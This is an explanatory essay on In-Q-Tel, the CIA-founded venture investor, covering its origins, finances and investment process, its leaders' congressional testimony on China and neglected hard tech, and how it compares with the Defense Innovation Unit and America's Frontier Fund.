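# In-Q-Tel in Congress and in the US debate over technology competition with China

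## What In-Q-Tel is and who has spoken for it

In-Q-Tel (IQT) is a non-profit company that invests US government money in start-ups whose products the country's intelligence agencies might use. The CIA set it up in 1999. Its early investments included the data-analysis company Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, as Erik German (2025) reported for Fortune in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*. In Congress and at policy forums, IQT's current and former leaders have argued that private investors neglect technologies the United States needs, that China exploits this neglect, and that government should fill the gap. They are hardly neutral, since IQT is itself one of the government's attempts to work through private investment.

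### Why the CIA wanted an investor

By the late 1990s the CIA was losing touch with the technology it depended on. *In-Q-Tel: A New Partnership Between the CIA and the Private Sector* (Yannuzzi 2000) gives the agency's account. The CIA had sponsored the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the Corona satellite, but commercial companies now led in information technology and attracted the money and talent. Many people in Silicon Valley knew little about what the agency needed, and smaller companies often refused government contracts because complying with federal purchasing rules cost too much. George Tenet, who became CIA director in 1997, recalled in his memoir that US intelligence agencies together lost billions of dollars in funding and almost a quarter of their workforce after the Cold War. John Reinert (2013) quotes the passage in *In-Q-Tel: The Central Intelligence Agency as Venture Capitalist*,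 a law-review article that is otherwise critical of the idea of In-Q-Tel.

The idea for In-Q-Tel came from Ruth David, who ran science and technology at the CIA. In 1998 a few agency staff spent four months presenting it to venture capitalists, chief executives and members of Congress, and changed it considerably in response to criticism. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, then agreed to found the corporation. It was a legal entity by February 1999, received its first CIA contract in March, and had about $28 million to spend in its first year. Congress had approved the plan, according to the *Report of the Independent Panel* (2001) from Business Executives for National Security (BENS), a group that brings business people into defense policy. The Q in the name refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.

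The case for founding IQT was mostly about access. Private money for information technology was plentiful in 1999, but the CIA could neither see nor reach what that money was producing. Yannuzzi wrote that IQT would invest mainly where agency needs overlapped with private interest, and would aim its research projects at areas where others spent little or nothing. In *Seven Questions About the Future of IQT*, Steve Bowsher, the current chief executive, similarly says that innovation had moved from big corporate laboratories to thousands of start-ups, and that the CIA wanted help following it there.

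IQT now describes its purpose more broadly. Its tax filing for the year to March 2025, which the data site Siviq reproduces as *In Q Tel Inc*, refers to the need to "catalyze investment in underfunded areas critical to national security". This implies that private investors neglect some of these areas. That may well be true, but the CIA's difficulties in 1999 are weak evidence for it, because they arose in a field that investors were investing heavily in.

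### Legal form, money and size

IQT is a Delaware corporation with the tax status of a charity, not a government agency or part of the CIA. An independent board of trustees governs it. The trustees include former defense and intelligence officials (Tenet has been a trustee) as well as business and university leaders. IQT works with the CIA under a charter agreement, which sets the general terms, and annual contracts. The agency modeled the first charter on a power that Congress had given the Pentagon to fund research outside the ordinary purchasing rules. As a result, IQT does not need CIA approval for the deals it negotiates, and IQT and its partner companies can keep ownership of what they invent, as long as the government retains the right to use it for government purposes.

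Yannuzzi also stressed that IQT was not a front company and that it would at first do only unclassified work. The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, an office inside the CIA, gave IQT unclassified descriptions of the agency's problems, and IQT looked for companies that might solve them. But according to German, some of IQT's portfolio companies are secret, as is the total it has invested since 1999.

Other agencies have joined the CIA as partners of In-Q-Tel. Lewis Rubinson (2026), an IQT vice president, lists them in his slides *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*: the FBI in 2004, the National Security Agency in 2009, the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security in 2010, British and Australian intelligence in 2018, and the Department of Energy in 2026. Rubinson compares these partners to the limited partners of a private fund, the outside institutions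 that supply its money and let its managers choose the companies.

IQT is a charity, so its tax returns are public, and they match the figures in the press fairly well. German gives about $1 billion in assets and about $100 million a year in public money. ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*, which collects the returns, shows $997.5 million in assets and $103.3 million in contributions for the year to March 2024, and $980.6 million and $114.2 million for the following year. Nearly all of the contributions seem to be government money. Impala's *IN-Q-TEL INC*, a profile on another charity-data site, puts government grants at more than 85 percent of IQT's 2025 revenue, and total contributions work out to 86 percent.

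The billion dollars is IQT's accumulated assets, not its yearly budget. Assets were $178 million in March 2011. The biggest jump came in the year to March 2021, from $625 million to $928 million, when IQT booked $202 million of program revenue on top of its usual grants. Gains on its start-up holdings are the most likely explanation. Of the latest total, $506 million is in investments made as part of its mission and $362 million is in publicly traded securities. The total is modest by industry standards. General Catalyst, a private firm that has invested alongside IQT several times, manages $32 billion.

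Yannuzzi listed among IQT's design goals that it should become self-sustaining over time and rely less on CIA funding, but this has not worked out. Although its investment gains have been large in some years, IQT could not cover its expenses of $134 million a year without contributions, which have roughly doubled since 2011.

The sources differ slightly on staff size. *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (Axios, 2026) reports about 180 people in May 2026, after about a dozen were laid off or left in a change of strategy. German's figure for July 2025 is "nearly 200". The latest tax filing lists 206, but that number includes everyone employed at any point in a calendar year, so it should be higher than the headcount on a given day.

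### From first meeting to working tool

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young, risky companies in return for equity, a share of ownership. They hope to sell that share some years later for far more than they paid, when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger one buys it. Reinert cites an industry estimate that about a third of the companies fail, so the successes have to be big. A strategic investor also buys equity, but mainly to gain use of the technology, with profit second. Large technology firms run such funds, and the BENS panel thought IQT was more like these than like an ordinary venture firm.

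An IQT investment begins with scouting. Junior staff comb magazines, blogs and newsletters and cold-call companies, a routine that Bowsher introduced soon after he arrived in 2006. His predecessor Christopher Darby told a House subcommittee that IQT vets thousands of companies a year and meets about a thousand of them, according to the House Intelligence Committee transcript *Emerging Technologies and National Security* (2020). Five years later Bowsher gave Fortune a similar number. IQT tries to get involved before a company has hired anyone to run sales. Darby said he visited Twitter's tiny San Francisco office about twelve years before the hearing, and three men there showed him a 140-character message about asparagus. He thought his team was wasting his time, but the team advised investing in software that could analyze Twitter posts rather than in Twitter itself.

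Scouting is useful even when IQT doesn't invest, because IQT writes up what it learns for its government partners. Bowsher recalled a CIA science director who valued IQT because, by the time anyone mentioned a new technology to him, IQT had already briefed him on it.

Promising companies then face a review, which Rubinson divides into technical, financial and security checks. The security check is meant to assure agencies that a company is safe to deal with. The technical check can be grueling. In 2004 a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology interviewed the heads of a dozen companies that IQT had backed, and one said a group of PhDs sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions that no commercial customer had ever raised. Most companies that IQT meets get no money. IQT counted more than 700 investments in its December 2023 announcement *Steve Bowsher Assumes Role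 of IQT Chief Executive Officer*, and Rubinson counts more than 850 in April 2026, which implies dozens a year.

IQT's money usually comes in two parts. The smaller part buys an equity stake, which Rubinson puts at $250,000 to $500,000, and private venture firms invest alongside it. IQT does not take control, though it may send an observer to board meetings. The larger part, up to $5 million, pays for a technology development agreement, under which the company adapts its product to what an agency needs. In an example Reinert borrows from the analyst Andrew Mara, a company has a new antenna, the CIA needs it at half the size, and IQT pays to shrink it. In older deals, about 15 to 20 percent of the money went into equity and the rest into licenses and adaptation work. IQT also makes some equity-only investments where it sees promise but doesn't need the product changed.

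The next step is a pilot, in which an agency tries the product. German describes a demonstration by Altaeros, a start-up with a communications blimp that could launch and fly itself. The blimp tore apart in the air in front of IQT staff and officials from an agency that German does not name. The officials suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from a supplier the military already used, and the redesigned blimp worked. A private investor could have paid for the repair but would have had a harder time getting the advice. Arranging such contacts is much of what IQT offers a young company.

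If the pilot goes well, an agency may adopt the product and keep using it after the trial. IQT's role largely ends at this point. Darby told the subcommittee that IQT is "not a government procurement vehicle", so an agency that wants the product has to find the budget and sign its own contract with a vendor. Yannuzzi expected this to be the hardest step, and wrote that if CIA managers did not take up what IQT found, the venture would count as a failure however well its companies did commercially. Nick Sinai, a venture-capital adviser who testified beside Darby, praised IQT but said it was a co-investor in only a few of the companies he worked with. He asked for a new government office to help companies through security clearances and purchasing and to connect them with programs that had money to spend, which IQT does not do for the market at large.

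### The speakers

Gilman Louie, IQT's first chief executive, was a 39-year-old video-game developer who had just sold his company. IQT needed someone Silicon Valley would take seriously. Louie now leads America's Frontier Fund, which launched in 2022 to invest in hard tech, meaning technology such as chips or quantum computers that takes a lot of capital and many years to bring to market.

Darby had been a vice president and general manager at the chipmaker Intel before he joined IQT, where he spent more than 17 years. IQT announced his retirement as chief executive on December 14, 2023, according to Jane Edwards (2023) at the trade site GovConWire. The tax filings that ProPublica collects date the handover to September 8 and 9, three months earlier. His successor, Bowsher, had been a partner in a Silicon Valley venture firm for eight years before he joined IQT in 2006, and became its president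 in 2021. Bowsher has spoken for IQT in interviews, on its website and at policy forums. At a Council on Foreign Relations event about a year after the handover, he said that his strategy was not dramatically different from Darby's. Tara O'Toole speaks for IQT on biotechnology. ProPublica's records list her as an executive vice president and senior fellow from the year to March 2017, and as director of B.Next, IQT's biology program, in the year to March 2021.

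Darby testified on February 12, 2020, before the House Intelligence Committee's Subcommittee on Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research. He said that he spoke only in a personal capacity, not for IQT or the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body he sat on that advised Congress and the president. But when the chairman, Jim Himes, asked how the country might rebuild its chip industry, Darby began by explaining how IQT works, and he had just given the subcommittee IQT's own figures for pilots and adoptions. Only Democrats questioned him, because the Republican members stayed away. Louie, who no longer worked for IQT when he testified, also spoke in a personal capacity.

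IQT counts testimony to Congress among its activities. In its latest filing, it classifies this testimony as nonpartisan research and analysis, which US tax law treats separately from lobbying, and reports no lobbying at all. Whatever its tax classification, the testimony comes from interested witnesses, since IQT lives largely on public money and Louie runs a fund in the field he wants government to support. Their testimony is good evidence of what they believe and what they want Congress to do, but it cannot show whether they are right about private investors or China.

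## What In-Q-Tel leaders told Congress about China and investment

Darby made the argument most fully in his February 2020 testimony. He began with a claim about national power, then discussed investors' habits, and ended by asking for public money. Louie and O'Toole later applied parts of the argument to chips and biotechnology.

### Darby's case for public investment

Darby (2020) wrote in *The Unseen Conflict*, his written statement for the hearing, that Europe gained power through the industrial revolution and the United States through information technology. He expected technology to decide the contest between great powers for the next fifty years too. He thought Washington too often saw technology only as a way to strengthen the military. In his view, a country now depends on commercial systems such as communications networks, computing, power grids and finance, and a country that supplies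 these systems to others gains influence without using force. He quoted Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, who told China's leader Jiang Zemin in 1994 that a nation without its own telephone switching equipment "was like one that lacked its own military".

Darby thought Americans were only partly investing in the right things to keep up with China. He described venture capital as a "pattern recognition business", in which investors look for companies like those that made money before. In 2020 that mostly meant software sold by subscription. This approach had been very profitable, but it led investors to pass over projects still in university laboratories, which they considered too early, and hard-tech companies such as chip makers, which they considered too expensive and risky. He said venture money had left chips because returns had fallen behind those in other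 sectors. The federal government spent $37 billion a year on university research but did little to help turn the results into products. Darby called this missing stage the commercialization gap.

Darby said Chinese investors were filling a gap left by American investors. He said they cared about China's long-term security and economic interests as well as profit, so they could fund start-ups just out of American universities and older companies that had not yet sold anything. He gave no figures, but the subcommittee did later that year in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*. Chinese venture investment reached a record $4.1 billion in 2018, even as China's overall direct investment was falling. This was a small part of all the venture capital raised in the United States, but it was concentrated in a few strategic technologies.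 Darby's argument depends on Chinese investors funding companies that Americans had turned down, and these figures don't show that they did.

Darby concluded that government had an "obligation" to invest where private investors would not, or where public money would draw them in. He asked for a national technology strategy, written jointly by government and industry, and an investment plan to match it. He also wanted immediate spending on "enabling infrastructure", meaning shared facilities that a start-up cannot build alone. His main example was a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Most American chip start-ups had no factory of their own and had to send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea.

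Darby said less about artificial intelligence in his testimony than one might expect from a member of the NSCAI. He said that almost every start-up now put the letters AI in its pitch, which made the label useless for telling where money was going. For AI, he asked for investment in talent and in the underlying technology, chiefly chips. He also wanted the government to fund infrastructure such as large data sets for machine learning. In his view, investors were neglecting mainly the hardware that AI runs on.

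Darby returned to AI when Representative Joaquin Castro asked what would happen if the United States lost these races. He said Ecuador, for example, had imported a Chinese surveillance system that used software from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. He suggested that a country might start with a Chinese network for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology, then add surveillance, health monitoring and mobile payments, until Americans had no voice in the norms that came with them. He compared this to an influence operation. His only source for the Ecuador example was a vague reference to the public domain, and most of the sequence he described was a forecast.

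### Industrial policy by another name

Himes, the chairman, said it was "culturally odd" for the United States to invest in some companies and subsidize others, and asked how Darby could get the chip industry he wanted in a country without an industrial policy. Darby said IQT's chip start-ups lacked tools, packaging plants and access to factories, but Himes cut him off before he answered the question. Near the end of the hearing, Darby came closer to answering it by describing what most people would call an industrial policy. He said government should first write down where the country meant to stand out over the long term, and then decide what to expect from start-ups, large companies and contractors.

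A year later, Darby argued more openly that government should choose priority technologies and invest in start-ups working on them. He did so in *The Innovation Wars*, a Foreign Affairs essay with his IQT colleague Sarah Sewall (Darby and Sewall, 2021). The essay otherwise adds little to the testimony. In *Amid Crises, Don't Neglect the War for Technology*, Sewall and Bowsher likewise complained that faith in the private sector had replaced the government's old role as a catalyst.

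Himes seems to have warmed to the idea. In January 2021 he spoke to Clark and Patt about Solyndra, a solar company that had failed after the Department of Energy backed it (*Winning the Innovation Race in the Intelligence Community*, 2021). In theory, such bets supported technologies that promised too little profit for venture capitalists but might still be amazing. Himes thought Congress had been quite wrong to spend a year denouncing the failure. He said, without giving numbers, that the program behind it had a better success rate than many venture capitalists.

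At the 2020 hearing, Representative André Carson asked about Attorney General William Barr's suggestion of buying shares in Nokia and Ericsson, the Finnish and Swedish network equipment makers, to counter Huawei. Darby preferred to back start-ups. He said American companies already made phones and the core of the network, so the only part of Nokia or Ericsson worth buying was the radio access network, the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest. He said small companies could reinvent that part at lower cost. According to the House Intelligence Committee transcript, he called Huawei "definitely beatable", but conceded that start-ups would probably not solve the problem right away.

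### What became of Parallel Wireless

Darby was referring to Parallel Wireless, a New Hampshire company. He told the subcommittee that it was the only US company in the running for a 5G infrastructure award at that year's Mobile World Congress, a large trade fair, and in his written statement he called it "proof that the U.S. can compete". IQT had invested in the company, which Darby mentioned when he answered Carson but not in the written statement. In that statement, he went on to praise a bill that would fund research into American 5G equipment.

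Parallel Wireless was an early supporter of Open RAN, a set of standards that lets mobile operators combine radio equipment from different makers. In mid-2022 it cut perhaps half its staff, or more. RCR Wireless News' *Analysts remain optimistic that the job cuts don’t suggest larger problems brewing* (2022) gave an outside estimate of 500 jobs, while The Mobile Network's *Parallel lives, but for how long?* reported hearing that up to 80 percent of about 1,000 employees might have lost their jobs. The company confirmed neither number. Nine months earlier it had talked of doubling in size, according to Fierce Network's *Parallel Wireless cuts staff, cites pace of open RAN adoption*. Its chief executive, Steve Papa, blamed the world economy, supply problems from the pandemic and the slow adoption of Open RAN.

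Darby had said that companies like Parallel Wireless struggled to raise money, but The Mobile Network describes a company that struggled to win big customers. Large operators in rich countries wanted 5G quickly and with as little risk as possible, so they chose established suppliers, and even those that promoted Open RAN paid Samsung the most. Parallel Wireless did better in poorer countries, and IEEE ComSoc's *Parallel Wireless deploys 1,500 Open RAN sites across Africa* describes its work in rural Nigeria. There it had to compete with the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE, which offered very low prices and credit with export guarantees. More investment in Parallel Wireless might have paid for some discounts, but it would not have given its customers cheap credit or persuaded cautious operators to choose a newcomer.

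In 2020 Papa wrote that the industry should invest in better radio chips, because Open RAN companies could hardly beat Huawei with the same chips that Ericsson and Nokia already used. This argument fits Darby's views on chips better than it fits his optimism about start-ups.

Parallel Wireless has survived. In February 2026 it announced a shared outdoor network in West Sussex, England, that several mobile operators can use (Parallel Wireless, 2026). But Huawei's position looks secure. About five weeks later, Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, wrote in Foreign Affairs that China was far ahead of the United States in making and deploying wireless equipment (*America Is Losing the Innovation Race*, 2026).

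### Louie on chips, O'Toole on biotechnology

Darby gave almost no figures for what investors were neglecting, but Louie (2022) gave some in testimony to a Senate Finance subcommittee on May 25, 2022. In 2021, US venture capitalists put $9 billion into hardware start-ups and $124 billion into software. Chip start-ups in China received six times as much money that year as comparable American ones. Louie counted this underinvestment as one of three market failures. Another was that East Asian countries had made it artificially attractive to build factories there. A chip factory cost 30 to 50 percent more over ten years in the United States, according to an estimate that the chip industry's trade association helped write. The third was the high cost of entering advanced manufacturing, which had left only TSMC and Samsung able to make the most advanced logic chips.

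Louie was more concerned about American investment in China than about Chinese investment in American start-ups, which Darby feared. US companies had invested $14 billion in electronics manufacturing in China, compared with $141 million of Chinese investment in similar projects in the United States. China often made foreign manufacturers form joint ventures and operate locally, which gave Chinese partners access to their technology. So, in addition to public funding, Louie wanted companies to disclose the risks of investing in authoritarian countries. He also wanted to share production with allies, since moving the whole chip supply chain to the United States would cost $1 trillion.

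O'Toole (2024) made a similar case for biotechnology to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party on March 7, 2024. Unlike Darby and Louie, she did not say she was speaking only for herself, and she drew openly on IQT's experience. About 85 percent of venture money for biotechnology went to companies working on medicine. Start-ups that used biology for other purposes had a harder time raising money, partly because nobody knew how large their markets would be. Companies building general tools that many products could use also had a harder time. Some had turned to foreign state funds, including Saudi Arabia's, which gained access to the technology without paying for the research behind it. Darby had described China gaining access to technology in the same way.

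O'Toole said that transformative technologies need "patient capital", money that can wait many years for a return, and that only government provides it. But companies have sometimes provided it too. Bell Labs, whose decline Darby had cited as a warning, belonged to a telephone company for most of its history and produced the first practical solar cell. The profits of a protected monopoly funded it, though, and few companies can count on such profits today.

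The figures from Louie and O'Toole show that investors put only a small share of their money into hardware, but that is not in itself a market failure. Software companies are cheap to start and can grow very fast. If investors avoid chips because the returns are lower, as Darby said, they are doing what their own backers pay them to do. Government has a reason to step in only if a chip industry benefits the country in ways that investors can't charge for. The most obvious such benefit is a secure supply of chips. Louie argued for this well, pointing out that the United States and its allies were then cutting Russia off from chips and that another country might one day do the same to the United States. But none of the three witnesses estimated what this security was worth, so their testimony gives Congress little help in deciding how much to spend.

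The claim that investors avoid hard tech is also no longer true in general. Even at the 2020 hearing, Sinai, the venture-capital adviser, mentioned that venture capitalists were backing a new generation of defense companies. In September 2025 alone, PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a quantum computer, raised $1 billion, and two AI chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, raised $1.1 billion and $750 million respectively. But these were large, late-stage investments made during an AI boom. They are little evidence that investors will fund a chip project still in a university laboratory or a company that wants to make materials with microbes, and investors probably do neglect ventures like those.

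### A rival diagnosis

Emily de La Bruyère (2025) suggests in *Innovation in the Crosshairs* that the United States might still lose to China even if Congress paid for everything Darby wanted. She is a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and testified to the Senate small-business committee on July 23, 2025. In her view, China is winning by acquiring technology cheaply from abroad and saving its own resources for applying it on a huge scale, not by out-innovating the United States. Some of that technology is stolen, but China gets most of it legally, through means such as investments and joint ventures. The solar cell came from Bell Labs, yet China now owns about 90 percent of the solar supply chain. She says Americans also led in developing 5G, and China built it.

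More American invention would then give China more to acquire. De La Bruyère wants Washington to protect the American market instead, by restricting Chinese investment and sales and by denying federal contracts and tax credits to companies that do research or manufacturing in China. She also wants it to help companies produce in the United States through cheaper energy and lighter regulation.

She and Darby agree on more than this suggests. She too thinks Chinese buyers look for American companies with valuable technology and no sales yet, such as Terrafugia, a struggling flying-car start-up that the Chinese carmaker Geely bought in 2017. And Darby's request for chip factories was about manufacturing at scale, which is where she thinks the competition is. Her account mainly weakens the case for his faith in start-ups, and the history of Parallel Wireless supports her to some extent, since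 the company had good technology but couldn't get it deployed widely enough. Her own remedy of protecting the American market would not have saved the company either, because it was losing to Huawei and ZTE in emerging markets.

De La Bruyère probably underrates Chinese research. O'Toole cited an Australian study in which China had a significant lead in top research papers on synthetic biology and biomanufacturing, and she said Chinese companies were starting to produce first-of-their-kind drugs. Reif thinks China has proved itself an "innovation powerhouse" over the past decade. But most of the leads he lists, including electric vehicles and batteries, are in manufacturing and deploying technology, where he and de La Bruyère agree.

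### What Congress did

In its 2020 report, a subcommittee of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence praised IQT but adopted little of Darby's program. It called the IQT model "remarkable", credited IQT with drawing in $16 of private money for every public dollar, and wrote that nearly 70 percent of its investments led to products that agencies had tested in the field. The first figure came from a 2013 VentureBeat article and the second from IQT's own website. The subcommittee recommended that intelligence agencies make more use of IQT's contacts and consider using its view of the start-up market to follow technology trends.

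The members wanted more federal money for basic research, easier hiring and faster purchasing. Public investment in hard-tech companies was not among their main recommendations, and they noted "with some satisfaction" that they were generally not calling for the central direction that characterizes Chinese policy. The Republican members, who had boycotted the hearing, complained in an appendix that the report did not discuss Chinese theft of technology and that the majority had shut them out of planning it. Himes said in January 2021 that a number of the recommendations had gone into that year's Intelligence Authorization Act.

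Congress gave Darby more of what he wanted in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion in subsidies for factories in the United States. It also put $1.5 billion into a fund for open 5G equipment. That fund grew out of the bill Darby had praised in 2020, which proposed $750 million for research and $500 million to help other countries buy trusted equipment. Congress had created the research fund in the defense authorization act for 2021 but gave it no money until the CHIPS Act.

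The witnesses can claim only a small part of the credit for the 5G bill and the chip subsidies. Senators from both parties had introduced the 5G bill before Darby spoke. Congress was already considering the chip subsidies when Louie testified, less than three months before they became law. He relied on a cost study that the industry had used to argue for them. Chip companies were lobbying hard, and many members already saw the need for subsidies because of a worldwide chip shortage and fears for Taiwan.

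Darby's request for a national strategy was less successful, at least in biotechnology, which he had told Himes was one of the two most important fields. Four years after his testimony, O'Toole told the House that the country still lacked a clear vision of what it needed biotechnology to achieve. She also asked Congress to fully fund the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act.

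## How In-Q-Tel compares with the Defense Innovation Unit and America's Frontier Fund

Congress paid for chip factories but left much of what Darby wanted to smaller institutions that work with one company at a time, including In-Q-Tel, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and America's Frontier Fund (AFF). DIU, a Pentagon office created in 2015, contracts with commercial companies for prototypes that the military can then buy. AFF, a private hard-tech investor run by Louie, launched with White House support.

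| | In-Q-Tel | Defense Innovation Unit | America's Frontier Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit company outside government | Office of the Pentagon | Non-profit that houses a for-profit fund |
| Source of money | Mostly the CIA and other partner agencies | The Pentagon's budget | Donations to the non-profit; public and private capital sought for investing |
| Instrument | Small equity stake plus paid development work | Prototype contract, no equity | Fund investment |
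| Stage of company | Up to two years before the first product ships | Has a fairly mature product | Hard tech that may need a decade or more |
| Customer | Intelligence agencies, increasingly the military too | The armed services | Mainly commercial markets |
| What counts as success | Agencies adopt the product | Troops get the product in quantity | Companies grow large and chip supply becomes more diverse |

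Most of the other differences follow from the last row. IQT can lose money on a company and still count it a success if agencies use the product. Kowal (2025) writes in an Army article, *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation*, that IQT measures success by adoption and effect on missions, not by financial returns. DIU owns no shares, so it gains nothing when a company does well in other markets. AFF's fund has to earn a return, but Louie has said that the most important measure is how diverse the chip supply chain becomes.

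### One sensor start-up, three kinds of help

Suppose two physicists leave a university with a quantum sensor that lets a drone navigate without GPS by measuring small differences in the Earth's magnetic field. The sensor works, but it is the size of a refrigerator and nobody has bought one.

IQT might well meet them at this stage. In *Frontline Innovations*, the transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations discussion with Doug Beck, then DIU's director, Bowsher described a typical IQT company as two people with some slides, six months to two years from shipping anything. IQT could buy a small stake and pay the physicists to shrink the sensor until it fits an agency's drone. Bowsher also said IQT's board observers can see offers from Chinese or Russian investors and introduce the company to American ones instead.

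IQT's few million dollars would not pay for a production line. AFF might fund one, and would in principle wait longer to get its money back. The two could invest in the same company without much duplication, since IQT would be paying for a feature that an agency needs and AFF for the company's growth.

DIU becomes useful once the sensor is a product. It publishes a military problem, such as drones getting lost when an enemy jams GPS, and invites companies to propose solutions in a few pages or slides. It hears pitches from the most promising companies and negotiates a prototype contract with one or more of them. The contract is an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most federal purchasing rules. If the prototype works, the military can award a production contract without holding another competition, which could spare the physicists a long wait with no income.

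DIU introduced this procedure, the commercial solutions opening, in 2016. Owen West, DIU's current director, told a House subcommittee that the procedure can take technology from solicitation to first use in months (West, 2026, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*). The physicists also have some chance, because the Department of War announced a DIU initiative in June 2026 to get mature quantum sensors and clocks to the armed forces.

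They would still need security clearances and permission to run their software on military networks. In 2020, Sinai had asked Congress for an office to help with such requirements. West said DIU was working on a bundled service for them, called Bridge. In September, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reported that DIU would soon invite proposals for a contract that speeds up clearances.

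The overlap is mostly between IQT and DIU. Both look for promising companies and pay them to adapt products for government, so the physicists might reasonably be unsure which to call first. Neither buys in bulk. The start-up could satisfy IQT, AFF and DIU and still go bankrupt if the Navy has no money in its budget for sensors. Beck said that some companies had laid people off even though their technology was doing well in Ukraine.

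### Bowsher and Beck on the division of labor

The Council discussion probably took place in spring 2024. By then Beck, who had spent 13 years at Apple, had run DIU for almost a year. Bowsher said IQT was best at helping companies win their first government customer. He called DIU "our scale partner" and said more than 25 companies, including Anduril, had worked with IQT and then grown through DIU.

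Bowsher explained the split between IQT and DIU by the kind of customer each serves. IQT looks for the few offices, more often in the intelligence agencies than in the military, that will try an unfinished product, ask for changes and put up with faults. DIU has to deal with customers who want a product they can buy now and soon use everywhere, as most of the Pentagon does.

Beck agreed, but he was less satisfied with early adopters. By his count, DIU had moved between 60 and 100 products into military use, depending on the definition, which he called "not even close to good enough". DIU had always required a military partner willing to adopt a product, and now it also wanted a way for that product to spread.

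Beck's and Bowsher's comments about money are more surprising, because Darby had told Congress in 2020 that investors were neglecting hard tech. Beck said there was plenty of capital, but the Pentagon had been "a pretty lousy counterparty" for it. Bowsher said American venture capitalists were investing in deep tech, which is roughly the same as hard tech, on a scale he had not seen in 25 years in the business. Half of IQT's own investment dollars went into hardware.

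Bowsher compared the government with the big banks of twenty years earlier. The banks told venture capitalists what technical problems they had, and investors funded ten or twelve companies to solve each one. A bank then bought a little from three or four of these companies and a lot from the best, whose investors made enough money to want to invest again. In defense, Bowsher thought, investors had funded the companies and agencies were trying them out, but too few had yet won a big contract. Beck called this cycle of funding, buying and reinvesting the American way of winning, and contrasted it with the Chinese way of directing government investment on a massive scale.

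If they are right, Congress would help defense start-ups more by giving the services money to buy new products than by investing in the companies. Their diagnosis suits them, since both ran organizations that introduce start-ups to government buyers. It also applies best to fields where Palantir and SpaceX had already shown investors that they could get rich. Bowsher's account of biotechnology suggests that other fields are different. None of IQT's partner agencies had put biology on the list of problems it sends IQT each year. When IQT asked why, the agencies agreed that biology was important but said it was not their job. Venture capitalists waiting for a signal from government would not have received one, but IQT set up a biology practice anyway.

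### The 2026 reorganization of DIU

When Beck spoke, DIU reported directly to the defense secretary, an arrangement that Congress had recently written into law. Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, changed this on January 9, 2026, in a Department of War memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*. The memo put DIU under the supervision of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and made Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer. Hegseth complained of "a tangle of overlapping organizations" and wrote that industry faced "a maze of competing front doors".

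Under the memo, DIU's one job is to speed up the military's adoption of products that commercial companies have already built. The research agency DARPA develops new technology, and the Strategic Capabilities Office looks for new ways to use existing weapons. DIU also became a "field activity", a more permanent status within the Pentagon. Michael oversees its strategy and resources, but DIU's director keeps the powers and access to the secretary that the law provides. According to the Defense Innovation Unit (2026), Michael was also DIU's acting director until West could take over that spring.

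Michael and West described the new arrangement a little differently when they testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee on May 14, 2026. Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, said that Hegseth had realigned DIU "under my leadership" to end years of fragmentation and duplicated effort. West wrote that DIU worked "in coordination with" Michael, and pointed out that the law still made its director one of the secretary's principal advisers. The two accounts are formally compatible, but in practice Michael's oversight of the budget probably matters more than West's legal standing, at least while Hegseth supports Michael.

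West wanted DIU to stay small, prove that a product or a way of buying works, and then hand the project to others who could expand it. DIU had already handed its list of approved drones to the agency that manages Pentagon contracts. He said the only measure of success that mattered was whether technology reached the troops.

His main example was the Drone Dominance Program, which started in February 2026 with $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. Companies compete in four rounds, and military operators fly the drones and choose among them. Each round is meant to bring larger orders, better drones and lower prices. This comes close to the steady demand that Beck and Bowsher had wanted. The program's $1.1 billion is more than DIU's whole 2024 budget, which a questioner at the Council put at nearly $1 billion.

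DIU's method has also spread through the Pentagon. In March 2025 Hegseth made commercial solutions openings and other transactions the default way to buy software. This is a success for DIU, but it also means software start-ups need DIU less.

### In-Q-Tel moves toward defense

In May 2026 Bowsher told Axios that IQT would make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomous systems, critical infrastructure and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack). IQT had consulted defense, intelligence and homeland security officials about the change. Bowsher said they agreed that government should shift a significant part of its spending from traditional contractors, which build small numbers of expensive weapons, to companies that will build "a large number of cheap, unmanned things". He expected a couple of these companies to become hugely successful.

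He may be right, and the war in Ukraine gives him good reason to think so. But IQT has invested in such companies, including the drone maker Neros, so he was also recommending that government buy from companies like those in IQT's portfolio. The change also takes IQT further from Darby's argument. Investors are not neglecting defense technology, since they made 290 deals worldwide in 2025, worth nearly $9.5 billion. The new strategy is better suited to getting products to soldiers quickly than to filling gaps that private investors leave.

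IQT was already working with parts of the military. In September 2025 it agreed to scout companies for the Army's Armaments Center, which develops guns and munitions. The Army, like the CIA, gives IQT a list of technical problems to work from. An official at the center told Kowal that it would gain access to companies it could not otherwise discover.

In October 2026, IQT reached a broader agreement with the CIA and the Pentagon's Critical Technologies office, which is part of Michael's organization. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), an account of the Pentagon's announcement, gives the terms. IQT will look for companies and check their technology in six areas: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy (lasers and microwave weapons), and hypersonics.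 Michael had cut the Pentagon's list of priorities from fourteen to these six. The Pentagon will find military sponsors for products that pass IQT's checks.

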